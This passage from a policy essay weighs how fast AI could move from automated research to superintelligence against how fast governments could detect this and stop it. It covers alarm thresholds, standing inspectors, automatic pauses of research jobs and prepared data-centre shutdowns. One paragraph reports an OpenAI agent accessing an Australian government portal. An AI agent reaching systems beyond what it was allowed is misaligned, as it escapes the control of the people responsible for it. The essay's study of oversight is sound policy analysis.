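Under the same assumptions, AI would cover a margin of 10 in about 11 months and a margin of 1,000 in about 18. Making the margin a hundred times larger would add less than seven months, compared with two and a half years at a constant pace. If research accelerates like this, setting the limit somewhat further below superintelligence adds little protection once AI has automated research. The early cap's advantage would come almost entirely from preventing that automation.

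The forecast starts from today's pace of research, which probably makes it too slow. Full automation should raise that pace at once, because the authors estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million expert researchers, provided that expert-level AI needs no more of it to run than today's models. Other assumptions may make the forecast too fast. The authors leave out shortages of computing power and data, and they acknowledge that their historical figures come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, which may have exaggerated how much software research achieves by itself. Under a cap that held computing power fixed, the acceleration could be weaker or fail to happen.

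Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects a faster takeoff. He told Lawfare in August that going from fully automated AI research to superintelligence might take a few months to a year, with a lot of uncertainty.

His group has repeatedly changed its estimate of when this period will begin. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, partly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. The Japanese technology editor Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new model's representative dates as May 2031 for an AI that can automate coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. These dates are more than three years apart, but the first marks an easier milestone than the automation of all research.

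Five days after METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define its arrival roughly as the point when a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

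In under a year, the same group moved from expecting automated coding in about 2031 to expecting a more demanding form of automation in 2027. They had good reason to respond to new evidence, and Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration this strong. But a government that relied on the earlier dates would have counted on several more years than the forecasters now think it has.

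Others who follow the subject closely have changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year. He argues that plans should work whether AI advances that quickly or takes longer. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extrapolates from the METR figures to superintelligence within a year, but calls the extrapolation naive. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people in the field still think extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

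Tom Davidson of Forethought, with Halperin and colleagues (2026), gives the longest of these times in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They simulated an economy in which AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth became infinite within six years. The simulation covers the whole economy, including the way higher output funds more research, so the six years don't estimate how long software alone would take to reach superintelligence. Software could pass a treaty's limit well before growth exploded in the rest of the economy.

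Most of these forecasts put the takeoff at between a few months and three years. They share many assumptions, and some share authors, so their rough agreement is weak evidence. If Narayanan is right that people will remain essential to the work between tasks, all of these forecasts are too fast.

### How long people take to notice and decide

Ordinary lawmaking is slower than almost any takeoff in these forecasts. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026, more than five years later. The first draft had no specific rules for such models, so legislators added them during negotiations. A treaty that left states, including rivals, to agree on a response after the alarm would face similar delays.

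News of an incident can take months to reach a government. An OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and the government received a report of it 84 days later, on 10 September. Häggström's six waits of 14 days would gain the same amount of time. If research ran at ten times its ordinary pace, AI could cross a margin of 10 before the first report arrived.

A gradual change is harder to notice than an incident. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that the scores of Anthropic's models began to rise about twice as fast around October 2025. METR reported the change on 5 November 2026, 13 months later. The table also gives 13 months for a margin of 10, a g of 3 and research at double speed, so in that case the first convincing outside estimate would have come as AI reached the line.

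Some of that delay was unavoidable, because a company has to finish several models before anyone can tell a steeper trend from a lucky result. But much of the delay arose because outsiders had no standing arrangement to see unreleased models.

States can act much faster in an emergency if the institutions already exist. On 21 August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States and Russia agreed on 14 September to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and the UN Security Council made the plan binding on 27 September. Inspectors reached Syria on 1 October. By the end of that month, Syria had made its declared equipment for producing and filling the weapons unusable.

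The whole process took ten weeks, which would just fit into the 2.5 months in the table but would be too slow if g were 6. That speed also depended on unusual advantages, since the Chemical Weapons Convention already had trained inspectors and agreed methods, and the United States was threatening military strikes. Even then, moving the declared chemicals out of the country took until June 2014, and investigators found that Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017.

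### Alarms, inspectors and a prepared shutdown

Defenders of an endpoint cap can reply that governments could decide what to do before an emergency. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing responses in advance and activating them as evidence comes in, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. A treaty could set an alarm threshold below the cap, put inspectors in place beforehand and require everyone involved to rehearse a shutdown.

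If governments need t years to respond, the formula implies that the alarm must sound while a margin of at least g^(s × t) remains. The next table assumes that research is going ten times as fast as normal.

| Time needed to respond | Margin if g = 3 | Margin if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 months | 6 | 20 |
| 6 months | 243 | 7,776 |
| 1 year | 59,000 | 60 million |

If states could respond within a month, they could permit AI quite close to superintelligence and still stop in time, but if they needed a year, they would have to start responding at a capability level so low that it would amount to an early cap. AI might well have reached that level already. The choice between an endpoint cap and an early cap therefore depends partly on how quickly governments can act.

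In theory, the full response to a worrying result could take a little over four weeks. This assumes that companies report every week, inspectors take two weeks to check the result, officials take one more to decide, and the operator stops the work within a day. That would fit within a 60-day wait before a new model could do research, but not within a 14-day one.

If experts disagree by a factor of 100 about how much effective compute superintelligence needs, a cautious government must set the alarm 100 times lower than the level in the table. AI also improves in jumps, because a frontier training run can take three months or more and its result arrives all at once. If the alarm were set 4.5 times below the cap and the next model were ten times better than the last, that model could pass both at once, and the alarm would give no warning. The margin between the alarm and the cap would have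 to exceed the largest likely jump, however quickly officials could respond.

An alarm based on the speed of research would not require knowing where superintelligence begins. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is an alarm of this kind. Cotra explains that the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans that by then it will have made its models harder to steal and will be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

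But people have already disagreed about whether the threshold has been met, so an alarm based on it may not settle the question. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought METR's evidence showed that the company already had. METR's best guess was about 2, and it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. A rule that required the whole range to be above 2 would not yet have triggered a response, but one that required only the top of the range to be above 2 would have. Treaty drafters would have to choose in advance whether they would rather risk a late alarm or a false one. If the alarm only starts an inspection, the second rule is clearly better, because the worst result of a false alarm is an unnecessary inspection.

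Standing inspectors would shorten the next step. The current arrangements are a modest start. Mother Jones reports that six METR staff are to have "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and that such access depends on company policy. Kokotajlo's plan goes much further. Monitors from the United States, China and perhaps neutral countries such as Singapore and Switzerland would work at every data centre used for new AI research, and companies would have to publish what they did there. Outside scientists could then spot problems that officials had missed, and a regulator that a company had won over could not easily hide them. The plan would save weeks of requesting data, but it would also reveal the methods that companies and governments most want to protect.

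The last step is stopping the work. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data centre operators to prepare ways of pausing particular AI research jobs. The pause could be automatic, since the operator could restart the jobs after a false alarm. Officials would then decide whether research could resume, and their delays would cost the company money instead of using up the safety margin. This works only if the pause is legally binding and nobody has copied the model elsewhere.

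Kokotajlo also worries that the agreement could break down after countries have built far more computing power than they had at the start. He guesses that ten times as much compute would make research about three times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would make it about ten times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would then take about five weeks. He therefore proposes that the parties prepare to destroy the data centres built under the agreement if it collapses, which would return them to roughly the computing power they started with. The threat might discourage cheating, but leaders would have to carry it out quickly during a crisis, and a mistake would be irreversible. Limiting the number of chips from the start would reduce the same danger without requiring that decision.

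A prepared response can thus leave room for an endpoint cap if the alarm comes at least one generation early and the pause does not wait for a political decision. Governments can test part of this response in advance. Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, and a treaty's members could use one to measure how long it takes to stop the chips after the first suspicious report. If stopping them took four months instead of one, the alarm would have to leave a margin of about 40 with a g of 3, or nearly 400 with a g of 6.
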